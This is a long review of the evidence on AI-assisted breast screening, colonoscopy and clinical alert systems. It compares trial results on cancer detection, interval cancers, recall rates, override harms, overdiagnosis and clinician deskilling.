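The Swedish MASAI trial used triage and marks together. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 of them. In the AI group, about 90% of the mammograms went to one radiologist instead of two, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. This reduced the reading workload by 44%.

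The detection rates below come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the group sizes from The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, and the interval cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
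| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial mainly tested whether AI-supported reading was non-inferior, which the researchers had defined in advance as increasing interval cancers by no more than 20%. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Because the upper end is below 1.20, the trial showed non-inferiority.

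The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. The 12% fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.41), and the result is compatible with anywhere from seven fewer interval cancers per 10,000 women to nearly three more. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is accurate for the counts but goes beyond what the trial established. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 vs 89), large (38 vs 48) or of a more aggressive type (43 vs 59). These differences are encouraging, but the researchers reported them only descriptively.

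The increase in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but fewer interval cancers explain only part of it. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group, a difference of about 76, while the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would have risen to 78%, because every extra cancer found at screening raises it.

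Many of the extra cancers would presumably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help those women. Others might never have caused symptoms. An expert panel argues in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the benefit is probably genuine because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But some small invasive cancers grow very slowly. The next round of screening would be more informative, since the AI group should have fewer cancers then if the program had simply found them early.

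MASAI is also the best available check on omission errors in practice. If radiologists had become careless with the mammograms that the program scored as low-risk, interval cancers should have increased, but an increase of more than 18% looks unlikely given the results. However, the trial measured only the net effect. Suppose that double reading finds 59 of 80 cancers. A radiologist with AI might miss three of those 59 because the program did not mark them, and find eight others because it did. The total would rise to 64, and the three new misses would not show up in the result.

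### PRAIM and the safety net

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of the introduction of the AI program Vara at 12 German screening sites. The study covered 461,818 women after exclusions, 260,739 of them in the AI group. It was not randomised, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes Vara.

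Vara tagged about 57% of all mammograms as "normal", and radiologists using its viewer could see this tag in their list before opening the images. The program also had a safety net for the most suspicious 1.5%. If a radiologist called one of these mammograms normal, the program showed a warning, the suspicious area and a prompt to reconsider.

| Safety net in the AI group | Number of mammograms |
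|---|---|
| Score high enough for a warning | 3,959 |
| Warning shown | 2,233 |
| Warning accepted | 1,077 |
| Woman recalled | 541 |
| Cancer found | 204 |

Radiologists accepted 48% of the warnings they saw. The 204 cancers were 12% of all cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed them, though in some cases the other radiologist might have flagged them anyway. Some of the 1,156 rejected warnings may have been for real cancers, and only later follow-up can show which.

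After statistical adjustment, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate was 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. Much of the gain was in detection of DCIS, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. The study has not yet shown whether interval cancers fell.

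The adjustment matters because radiologists chose, for each mammogram, whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it to read the mammograms tagged normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had better tools for difficult images. Suspicious cases therefore tended to end up in the comparison group. The researchers had to change their analysis plan to give more weight to pairs of readers who used both kinds of software. Before adjustment, the recall rate was 44.5 per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 in the comparison group, so the finding that AI did not increase recalls depends on the statistical model. A test with a made-up intervention found no sign of remaining bias in cancer detection, but its margin of error was about 10% in each direction.

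PRAIM can also be checked for omission errors, because the program scored the comparison group's mammograms without showing the results. Among the mammograms it rated normal, radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 without AI and 20 in 154,891 with it, or 2.3 and 1.3 per 10,000. Radiologists who read less carefully after seeing the "normal" tag would produce this pattern. However, the comparison rests on 45 cancers and is not adjusted for the radiologists' choices. Radiologists also recalled slightly more of these women with AI (1.2%) than without it (1.1%), which does not suggest that they had stopped looking.

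### ScreenTrustCAD and the consensus meeting

In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 54,991 women, two radiologists and the AI program Lunit each read every mammogram, and a flag from any of the three sent it to a consensus meeting. This let researchers compare combinations of readers on the same women. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0% to 9%) and recalled 4% fewer women.

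In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues then examined how the meetings treated flags from different readers. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Who flagged the mammogram | Flagged | Recalled | Cancers | PPV of recall | Cancers per 100 flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% | 1.0 |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% | 0.5 |
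| Both radiologists, not AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% | 1.4 |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25.0% | 9.7 |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% | 28.3 |

Women flagged by one radiologist were recalled at the meetings three times as often as women flagged only by AI. Among the women recalled, however, those flagged only by AI were more than six times as likely to have cancer. This looks like under-reliance on the AI.

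Part of the gap in PPV could come from stricter selection, because a meeting that recalls only the most convincing AI flags will find cancer in a larger share of the women it recalls. But selection does not explain the whole gap. If the meetings had recalled AI-only flags at the same 14.2% rate, they would have recalled 268 women instead of 86. Even if none of the additional women had cancer, the PPV would have been 7%, still twice the PPV for flags from a single radiologist.

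The absence of a flag from the software was also informative. When both radiologists flagged a mammogram and the software did not, the meetings recalled more than half of the women, but only 2.5% of those recalled had cancer. Not recalling these women would have avoided 351 false recalls but missed nine cancers, which many screening programmes would not accept.

Distrust of software is only one possible reason for this behaviour. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* quotes the researchers as cautioning that mammograms flagged only by AI may contain signs that are less obvious to a radiologist. If nobody at the meeting can see anything at the marked spot, a recall is hard to plan and to justify to the woman. Counting the interval cancers among the 1,800 women with AI-only flags who were not recalled would show how many correct flags the meetings dismissed.

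### AI as the second reader in Britain

In February 2025, the British government announced EDITH, a trial planned to include nearly 700,000 women. It is meant to test whether one specialist with AI can do screening work that now takes two.

Another study of Google's software, in the National Health Service, shows why a trial in working clinics is necessary. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first tested the software on 115,973 old mammograms. The software had a higher sensitivity than the first human reader (54.1% compared with 43.7%) and a slightly lower specificity (94.3% compared with 95.2%). Both sensitivities are low partly because the researchers counted cancers diagnosed up to 39 months later. In a simulation, using the software as the second reader cut reading time by 32% and increased detection by 17.7%.

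The researchers then ran the software at 12 sites without letting it affect anyone's care. The scores had shifted compared with the old mammograms, so the threshold needed resetting. A hospital using the original threshold would have had a different flag rate from the one expected from the tests. The simulation also could not show how radiologists at a real consensus meeting would respond to the program's flags. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists mostly rejected such flags.

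### Sending women straight to another test

An AI score can also determine who gets an additional test, which leaves less room for a radiologist to dismiss a correct flag. ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial in Stockholm, tested this use on women whose mammograms radiologists had already read as negative. In *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024) used a program that some of them had developed to score the mammograms of 59,354 women. They invited the women with the highest 6.9% of scores, and 1,315 agreed to take part. Half were randomly assigned to have an MRI scan.

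Of the 559 women who had the scan, 95 (17%) needed further investigation, and 36 had cancer. That is 64 cancers per 1,000 scans, compared with 16.5 in an earlier Dutch trial that selected women by breast density alone. The two trials had different populations, so the comparison is indirect.

The main result followed on 30 November 2026. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that over 27 months, "early detection failure" occurred in 26.1 per 1,000 women without the MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 with it. The term covers interval cancers, invasive cancers larger than 15 mm and cancers that had reached the lymph nodes. Interval cancers alone fell by 19.4 per 1,000.

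The reduction is large, but the rates correspond to only about 17 women in one group and three in the other. At least three of the cancers found by MRI had already spread to lymph nodes, and about a quarter measured 17 mm or more. The rate of 4.8 therefore probably leaves out some cancers that MRI detected at a late stage. The trial also compared MRI with no MRI among women the program had selected. It is good evidence that these women benefit from earlier detection, but it did not test whether the program selects better than another method, and it does not show that radiologists read mammograms better with AI.

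### Thresholds and the number of cancers in the pile

Recall rates have fallen in some screening programmes and risen in others after they introduced AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that false positives in Denmark's national programme fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In the programme studied in *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, recalls rose from 5.4% to 6.1%, while detection rose from 5.8 to 9.0 cancers per 1,000. The effect on recalls depends largely on how readily the AI flags cases and who can overrule it.

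*Large Mammography Study Shows Mixed Results with AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Hall, 2025) describes a study at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which Iris Chen and colleagues ran the program Transpara on 26,693 old digital mammograms. The radiologists had recalled 7.2% of the women. If nobody had overruled the program, recalling every woman it rated as elevated risk would have raised this to 14%, and including those at intermediate risk would have raised it to 41.8%. About 97% of the elevated-risk flags were false.

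That study shows how much harm radiologists could do by deferring to the program at a badly chosen threshold. It does not show that AI increases recalls in practice, because no radiologist saw the program's results. Chen and colleagues warn that radiologists might feel compelled to recall women with intermediate scores, or defer to the program even if they tried to be selective. Vara's safety net avoided much of this risk by warning about only 1.5% of mammograms.

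Radiologists' own thresholds shift with the number of cancers they encounter. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, assembled 758 old mammograms, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. Three breast radiologists read the set without AI, then again at least six weeks later with Lunit's scores and marks. Both rounds included double reading and consensus. The researchers also had the original screening decisions, made when these images were scattered among thousands of normal ones.

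| Reading of the same 758 mammograms | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |
| Program alone | 69% | 96% |

Nobody had told the study radiologists how many cancers to expect, but they seem to have noticed that there were many and become more suspicious. The program kept its usual threshold, which earlier work had set to match an average radiologist in ordinary screening. Seeing its results moved the radiologists back towards that threshold, and the individual readers withdrew 168 suspicions and added only six. The withdrawal was right in 111 of the 168 cases, but in the other 57 the woman had cancer. After consensus, AI had led the radiologists to miss 39 cancers they had found without it and to find 16 they had missed.

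AI lowered these radiologists' sensitivity, but they also wrongly recalled 71 fewer of the 379 healthy women. Their sensitivity with AI was still higher than that of the original screening. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only three readers, and they always used AI in the second round.

Triage could cause the same shift. A group of high-risk mammograms contains more cancers than usual, so radiologists may recall women from it more readily, even if they see no marks on the images. They may become less suspicious of the low-risk group, where weeks can pass without a cancer.

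### Why laboratory and trial results differ

In the experiment by Taib and colleagues, readers' sensitivity for cancers that the program had missed fell from 71% to 39% with AI. In MASAI, overall sensitivity was higher with AI. Both results can be right because the studies measured different things under different conditions.

In practice, a program wrongly tags as normal far fewer of the cancers that radiologists would find than it did in Taib's experiment. In PRAIM's comparison group, where nobody saw the tags, only 25 of the 1,202 cancers that radiologists detected were in mammograms that the program rated normal. If those radiologists had accepted every "normal" tag, they would have missed about 2% of the cancers they found. The safety net contributed 12% of the cancers in the AI group, so detection could have increased even if radiologists had always accepted the tag. Eisemann and colleagues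 calculated that if nobody had read the mammograms tagged normal, the increase in detection would have been 16.7% instead of 17.6%.

This calculation works for Vara partly because it labels a mammogram normal only when its confidence is very high. It left most of the others unlabelled, so radiologists had less advice to over-trust. A program that marks images at an ordinary screening threshold leaves more cancers unmarked. Lunit on its own missed 31% of the cancers in the prevalence study, though radiologists in ordinary screening would also have missed many of those.

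Some of the loss in laboratory studies may also come from the prevalence effect. In the studies of real screening programmes reviewed in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence*, between 0.6% and 1.2% of women had cancer. In Taib's experiment, two-thirds had cancer, and without AI the readers were suspicious of most of the healthy women whom the program had wrongly flagged. Readers this suspicious can lose a lot of sensitivity when a program calibrated for ordinary screening reassures them. Radiologists in ordinary screening recall very few women, so the same program can raise their sensitivity more than it can lower it.

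Double reading can catch cancers that one reader misses. In *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*, first readers had a sensitivity of 63.5%, and the full process of two readers and arbitration reached 74.0%. If AI leads one reader to overlook a cancer, another who has not seen the AI's output may still find it. In 59% of the AI group's examinations in PRAIM, only one of the two radiologists used the AI viewer, and the other could not see the AI's results.

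Double reading cannot explain the result in MASAI, where most mammograms in the AI group had one reader. Triage may have helped by sending the mammograms most likely to show cancer to two radiologists. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* points out that human and AI errors only partly overlap, so the program and the radiologist may also have corrected some of each other's errors.

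Consensus meetings mainly protect against commission errors. In ScreenTrustCAD they stopped 95% of the AI-only flags from becoming recalls, and in PRAIM about half of the accepted warnings ended without a recall. When a radiologist follows a false flag in an experiment, it counts as an error, but in these programmes her colleagues can still correct it. The ScreenTrustCAD figures suggest that the meetings also cause some cancers to be missed.

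Training probably helps too, but the trials cannot show how much because no group worked without it. All the radiologists who used Vara's viewer learned beforehand what its tags and warnings meant. They could also get to know its weaknesses over many months, whereas Taib's readers had little experience with AI.

### Programmes with one reader

In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, without a consensus meeting. The trials in double-reading programmes therefore do not directly show how AI would affect US screening, and Dembrower and colleagues say this about their own results.

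In PRAIM, radiologists accepted 1,077 safety-net warnings, which colleagues at consensus meetings then reduced to 541 recalls. If a single radiologist had recalled every woman for whom she accepted a warning, the PPV of these recalls would have fallen from 38% to 19%. That is still higher than the 14.9% for the study's recalls without AI, so the safety net might well be worthwhile in a single-reader programme, but it would produce about twice as many recalls for the same cancers.

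A randomised trial in England tested whether one reader with the older CAD software could replace two readers of film mammograms. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports that the single reader with CAD found 198 of 227 cancers and the two readers found 199. The recall rate was 3.9% with CAD and 3.4% with two readers. CAD performed better in this trial than in American clinics, but the trial compared it with a second reader, while the American studies compared it with one radiologist working alone.

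AI-STREAM, a study in South Korea's national programme, is closer to the American situation because it used modern AI with single reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls. This suggests the gain in detection does not depend on a second reader. The result does not show whether the extra cancers would have caused harm.

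American data on modern AI are harder to interpret. In a study of more than 747,000 women, which Diagnostic Imaging reported from a radiology conference, women who paid extra for AI-enhanced screening had a 21% higher recall rate and a 15% higher PPV. These figures imply that radiologists found about 39% more cancers per woman screened. But women with a family history or a worrying symptom may have been more willing to pay, which would raise both figures even if the AI had no effect.

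MASAI's results apply in part to American clinics. The trial shows that one radiologist with AI can read most mammograms without a large increase in interval cancers, at least when the program sends the riskiest ones to a second radiologist. A clinic that buys the same software but keeps a single reader for every mammogram would be using a setup the trial did not test. Its radiologists would probably also start with a much higher recall rate than Sweden's roughly 2%. A clinic could copy more of the trial by arranging a second reading for high-risk mammograms only. AuntMinnie's *Should U.S. radiologists double read mammograms?* describes a study of double reading in which consensus review reduced recalls without affecting cancer detection, so a second opinion before recall might also limit the false alarms that AI adds.

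## What harm to patients has been shown

Most studies of alerts and screening software count overrides, wrong readings or recalls. These can lead to injury but often don't. For example, a doctor may override a correct warning about an interaction between two drugs, and the patient may take both without harm.

### From a wrong output to an injured patient

Software usually contributes to an injury by giving a wrong output, or by giving a correct one among so many irrelevant ones that nobody reads it. The clinician then makes a mistake, such as ordering an unsafe drug or clearing an abnormal scan. Unless a pharmacist, a second reader or a later test catches the mistake, it changes the patient's care, which may injure them. To show that the software did harm, researchers also need evidence that the patient would have done better without it.

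| Type of study | What researchers observe | What they have to infer |
|---|---|---|
| Reader experiment with wrong advice | The software's output and the clinician's answer | Whether a colleague would have caught the mistake, and whether the patient would have suffered |
| Chart review after overrides | The override, the drug given and any injury | Whether following the alert would have prevented the injury |
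| Randomised trial of an alert or a screening tool | Patients' outcomes with and without the software | Which errors or decisions produced the difference |
| Investigation of one incident | The whole sequence, reconstructed afterwards | How often such incidents happen |

Some harm is more direct. A false flag can lead to a biopsy even if every clinician follows the rules, and a correct alert can prompt a treatment that harms the patient.

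### Overridden alerts in intensive care

A 2018 study by Adrian Wong and colleagues (not one of the teams that tested Epic's sepsis model) examined whether patients were injured after clinicians overrode drug alerts. In six intensive care units at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, clinicians overrode 88.5% of alerts of the types studied. The researchers selected 2,448 overrides of alerts likely to matter, and two pharmacists judged 81.6% of these overrides appropriate, using criteria set in advance.

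In 1,636 cases the patient then received the drug. Reviewers who did not know the pharmacists' verdicts searched the charts and found 56 adverse drug events, meaning injuries from a medicine. They considered only four definite, and the other 52 could have had another cause. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* gives the rates by type of alert.

| Type of alert | Events per 100 appropriate overrides | Events per 100 inappropriate overrides |
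|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 0.6 | 11.5 |
| Drug interaction | 2.0 | 11.4 |
| Dose | 11.1 | 17.6 |
| Drug unsuitable for older patients | 0 | 11.1 |
| Kidney function | 0 | 30.8 |

The study's headline rates are 2.74 events per 100 appropriate overrides and 16.5 per 100 inappropriate ones. These match the simple averages of the two columns, which give rare alert types as much weight as common ones. Interaction alerts made up about three-quarters of the overrides, so their rates of 2.0 and 11.4 are a better guide to the typical difference. Some of the other rates are based on very few events, such as the four that followed dose alerts.

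After adjustment for age, sex and a score of organ failure, the odds of an event were about six times as high after an inappropriate override (odds ratio 6.14, 95% confidence interval 4.63 to 7.71). But those three factors don't account for everything that makes an intensive care patient likely to have a bad reaction.

The QT interval, a measurement on an electrocardiogram, is a particular problem for the comparison. Most of the interaction alerts concerned drugs that lengthen it. A long interval raises the risk of a dangerous heart rhythm, and the researchers counted a reading above 500 milliseconds as an adverse event even if the patient felt nothing. Such readings made up 36 of the 56 events. The pharmacists' criteria also included the patient's QT interval before treatment. Patients who started with a long interval were presumably more likely to have their override judged inappropriate,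 and also more likely to pass 500 milliseconds whatever drug they received.

The single life-threatening event shows why it is difficult to attribute harm to an override. A patient arrived with a QT interval of 535 milliseconds and was receiving quetiapine for agitation. A clinician overrode an alert about adding the antidepressant trazodone to the HIV drug ritonavir. The patient's heart stopped, and they died a few days later. The reviewers classed the drug's role as possible, because the patient was already in danger before the override.

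If inappropriate overrides caused the whole difference for interaction alerts, avoiding 100 such overrides would prevent about nine events, most of them abnormal readings. The study can't show that they did, because it had no comparable patients whose doctors had followed the alerts. It also doesn't show why clinicians overrode the alerts, so it can't show that alert fatigue caused the injuries.

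The review of overrides cites three more studies in which inappropriate overrides were associated with a higher risk of adverse events. AHRQ PSNet's *Evaluation of medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides* (2017) summarises an earlier retrospective study by Wong's group of more than 47,000 overridden alerts. The vast majority of the overrides were appropriate and did no harm, but the researchers identified seven adverse drug events.

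### A stop that delayed needed drugs

A randomised trial at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals, published in 2010, tested whether forcing doctors to obey an alert is safer than letting them ignore it. The alert was a near-compulsory stop on prescribing warfarin together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, the antibiotic in the UCSF overdose, which makes bleeding more likely in patients on warfarin.

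*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the stop as a window that blocked an order for one drug when the patient was already taking the other. The clinician could get past it by phoning the pharmacist or by recording that the patient needed the antibiotic to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. The trial randomised 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to this system or to the hospital's usual practice, in which a pharmacist phoned to warn them.

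The stop changed prescribing far more than ordinary alerts do. Clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%), compared with 20 of 148 conflicts (13.5%) in the comparison group, where the system recorded the conflict but did not show the alert. At the comparison group's rate, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have ended without a reorder, so the stop prevented roughly 85 reorders. Its effect weakened after the first three months, which suggests clinicians were learning to get around it.

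But four of the 52 patients whose orders triggered the stop had a delay or gap in treatment they needed. One waited three days for the antibiotic, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three days. The ethics board ended the trial early. Before the trial began, the board had questioned whether it was ethical to deny the comparison group the alert.

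The patients' records showed no infection or blood clot that the delays could have caused, so the trial demonstrated dangerous delays but no injury. Preventing a single serious bleed would arguably have outweighed these four delays. Strom and Schinnar say that weighing the stop's benefits against its harms would have required reviewing the records of patients who received both drugs. Obeying the alert was a mistake for these four patients, and counting a drug that nobody reordered as a "desired response" hides that.

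### Kidney-injury alerts and deaths

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger trial that measured deaths directly. It randomised 6,030 patients whose blood tests showed a sudden loss of kidney function, at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. For half of them, a pop-up about the kidney injury appeared whenever a clinician opened the patient's record. It included a set of tests to order, and did not reappear for 48 hours after a clinician agreed or disagreed with it. For the other half, the system recorded the alert without showing it.

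Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, needed dialysis or suffered worsening kidney injury. The alert made no detectable difference overall, but the results varied between hospitals.

| | Four teaching hospitals | Two non-teaching hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 5,265 | 765 |
| Relative risk of death, dialysis or worsening (95% confidence interval) | 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07) | 1.49 (1.12 to 1.98) |
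| Relative risk of death (95% confidence interval) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) | 1.82 (1.22 to 2.72) |

At the non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of 386 without them (8.6%). That is about 27 more deaths than there would have been at the lower rate.

Randomisation makes this stronger evidence of harm than the comparison of overrides in Boston. Before alerts began at these two hospitals, the researchers had also planned to compare hospitals, but they grouped them into teaching and non-teaching only after seeing the results. With six hospitals, some will do worse than average by chance, and a label chosen afterwards can make the worst ones look like a meaningful group. Still, the difference in the risk of death between the two groups was large (p = 0.001), so chance doesn't easily explain it.

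Wilson and colleagues also could not explain how the alert might have led to the deaths. Clinicians who saw the alert ordered intravenous fluids slightly more often (for 38.4% of patients, compared with 34.8%), and extra fluid can harm someone with heart failure, which 44% of the patients had. But the recorded changes in care did not appear to explain the deaths. The researchers had warned that kidney injury has no proven treatment, so an alert could prompt needless or harmful action even when the diagnosis is right.

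The rest of the evidence on kidney alerts is mixed. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies of 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths. Kidney injury progressed less often with alerts, but more patients received dialysis. The extra dialysis could mean that doctors recognised serious cases sooner, or that some patients had a burdensome treatment they did not need. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that an earlier trial by Wilson's group also found more dialysis among surgical patients. It adds that seven of ten non-randomised studies reported better outcomes, while the three randomised trials were less favourable. Before-and-after comparisons may therefore have made these alerts look better than they were.

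A later trial by Wilson's group restricted alerts to patients taking a drug that might worsen the injury, so the clinician had a specific drug to stop. In Zoler (2022), *EHR alerts flag acute kidney injury and avert progression*, Wilson says these alerts led clinicians to stop more of these drugs "without endangering patients". Outcomes improved in one subgroup of more than 5,000 participants. The possible harm in the 2021 trial may therefore come from alerts that give a diagnosis without a useful response, though neither trial compared the two kinds of alert.

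### What a false positive leads to

A false flag in screening can leave a person worse off even if every clinician responds to it correctly. A woman recalled after breast screening may have more X-rays or an ultrasound scan, and sometimes a biopsy, which can hurt and bruise. She may lose a day's work and spend days or weeks worrying about cancer. The health service pays for the appointments and laboratory work.

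Screening without the software also recalls healthy women, so only the extra false positives count as harm from the software. In MASAI, specificity was the same with and without AI, so the software added few or no false recalls. The older CAD software added many more.

Researchers have to ask recalled women how anxious they became and how long the anxiety lasted, because recall counts do not measure either. Ideally, they would ask both before the result and some months after the all-clear. They also need to compare the answers with those of women who were not recalled, since otherwise they could mistake ordinary worry about cancer for an effect of the recall.

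A false alarm could also put a woman off later screening, or make her more careful to attend. Suppose one in 20 of the 149 healthy women recalled per 10,000 in the MASAI example never returned. Programmes would lose about seven women per 10,000 screened and, at a cancer rate of eight per 1,000, would miss about 0.06 cancers in the next round. The loss would grow with higher recall rates and over many rounds, but the effect on attendance would have to be much stronger to cancel out even one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women.

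During a colonoscopy, a false flag can lead to surgery on the spot. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* lists laboratory costs and anxiety as possible results of the extra harmless polyps that doctors remove when they use AI. It contrasts these with the nine seconds that AI adds to the examination, which probably don't matter. The increase in removals was measured, but it does not show how many patients had bleeding or other complications as a result.

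### Why finding more cancer may not help

A true positive can also harm the patient when the disease would never have caused symptoms or death. This is called overdiagnosis. A patient with a correctly diagnosed cancer of this kind may have surgery, radiotherapy or years of drugs that cannot help her. Usually nobody can tell that she was overdiagnosed, and she may believe that screening saved her life.

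Software that detects more cancers may therefore have found dangerous cancers early enough to cure them, found them earlier without changing the patient's outcome, or found harmless cancers.

Survival figures don't distinguish between these possibilities. Suppose a woman would have developed symptoms of breast cancer at 67 and died of it at 70. Screening finds the cancer at 63, but treatment does not work and she still dies at 70. She survives seven years after diagnosis instead of three, which improves five-year survival, but she lives no longer and spends four more years as a cancer patient.

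A better method is to follow two randomised groups for years and compare all the cancers diagnosed in each. If software only finds cancers earlier, the other group should catch up as its cancers appear at later screenings or cause symptoms. Any lasting excess suggests overdiagnosis. In MASAI, adding the cancers found at screening to those found between screenings gives about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. If all 65 extra cancers were found earlier than they otherwise would have been, the AI group should have about 65 fewer than the other group in later years. If it has only 40 fewer, about 25 may have been overdiagnosed. Random variation makes such differences hard to measure in a single trial.

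Even that comparison would not prove that fewer women die. Deaths from breast or bowel cancer can take a decade or more to appear, and a trial that measured them would need very large groups. The effect of AI-assisted colonoscopy on deaths is still unknown. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* expresses the hope that ACCEPT, a large trial that randomises people to screening colonoscopy with or without AI, will provide an answer.

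### Do doctors get worse without the software?

Four Polish centres taking part in ACCEPT also provided the first data on whether using AI changes what doctors find when they later work without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced detection software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before and the three months after the software was introduced.

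Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. According to Rogelberg (2025), Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that over-reliance on AI was partly responsible.

If the decline is real, doctors left some adenomas in place that they would otherwise have removed. But the study didn't follow the patients to see whether any developed cancer. Doctors found almost the same number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and they found six cancers before and eight after. The additional adenomas they missed may therefore have been mostly small ones, which are the least likely to become dangerous.

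The study has the weaknesses of any before-and-after comparison. ACCEPT randomised patients to AI or no AI, but that does not make patients in winter comparable with patients in autumn. Sánchez lists time trends, seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients as possible explanations. The doctors also seem to have been busier after AI was introduced, and doctors with more patients in a day may search less carefully with or without AI. There were 795 eligible colonoscopies before AI and 1,382 after it, including those done with AI, even though the study left out the first 100 at each centre.

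Later studies did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tracked how often 13 doctors in Norway found a polyp of at least 5 mm. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies done before the doctors had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Mori also worked on the Polish study.

| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
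|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after AI was removed than before it was introduced. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding such a polyp were 7% lower, with a confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish study had estimated that the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower. Among the 13 Norwegian doctors, six found polyps less often after AI was removed, five more often, and two about as often.

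Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect might be temporary. A doctor who expects the software to point things out may search less thoroughly, then return to searching thoroughly once the software is permanently removed. The Norwegian measure also leaves out polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones the Polish doctors missed. The experienced Norwegians found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to do worse once it was removed.

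A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues is closer to the Polish situation, because only half of the rooms at its hospital had the software. Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI did not decline at that hospital, and improved among doctors who already found many adenomas. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls this reassuring. But doctors can improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide a small loss of skill from using AI.

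A change in attention may explain what happened in Poland better than "deskilling" does, because doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience are unlikely to have forgotten within three months what an adenoma looks like. Such a change would be a problem mainly on days when the software is unavailable. The studies provide little evidence about doctors who train with AI from the start and never learn to search without it.

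### What incident reports can add

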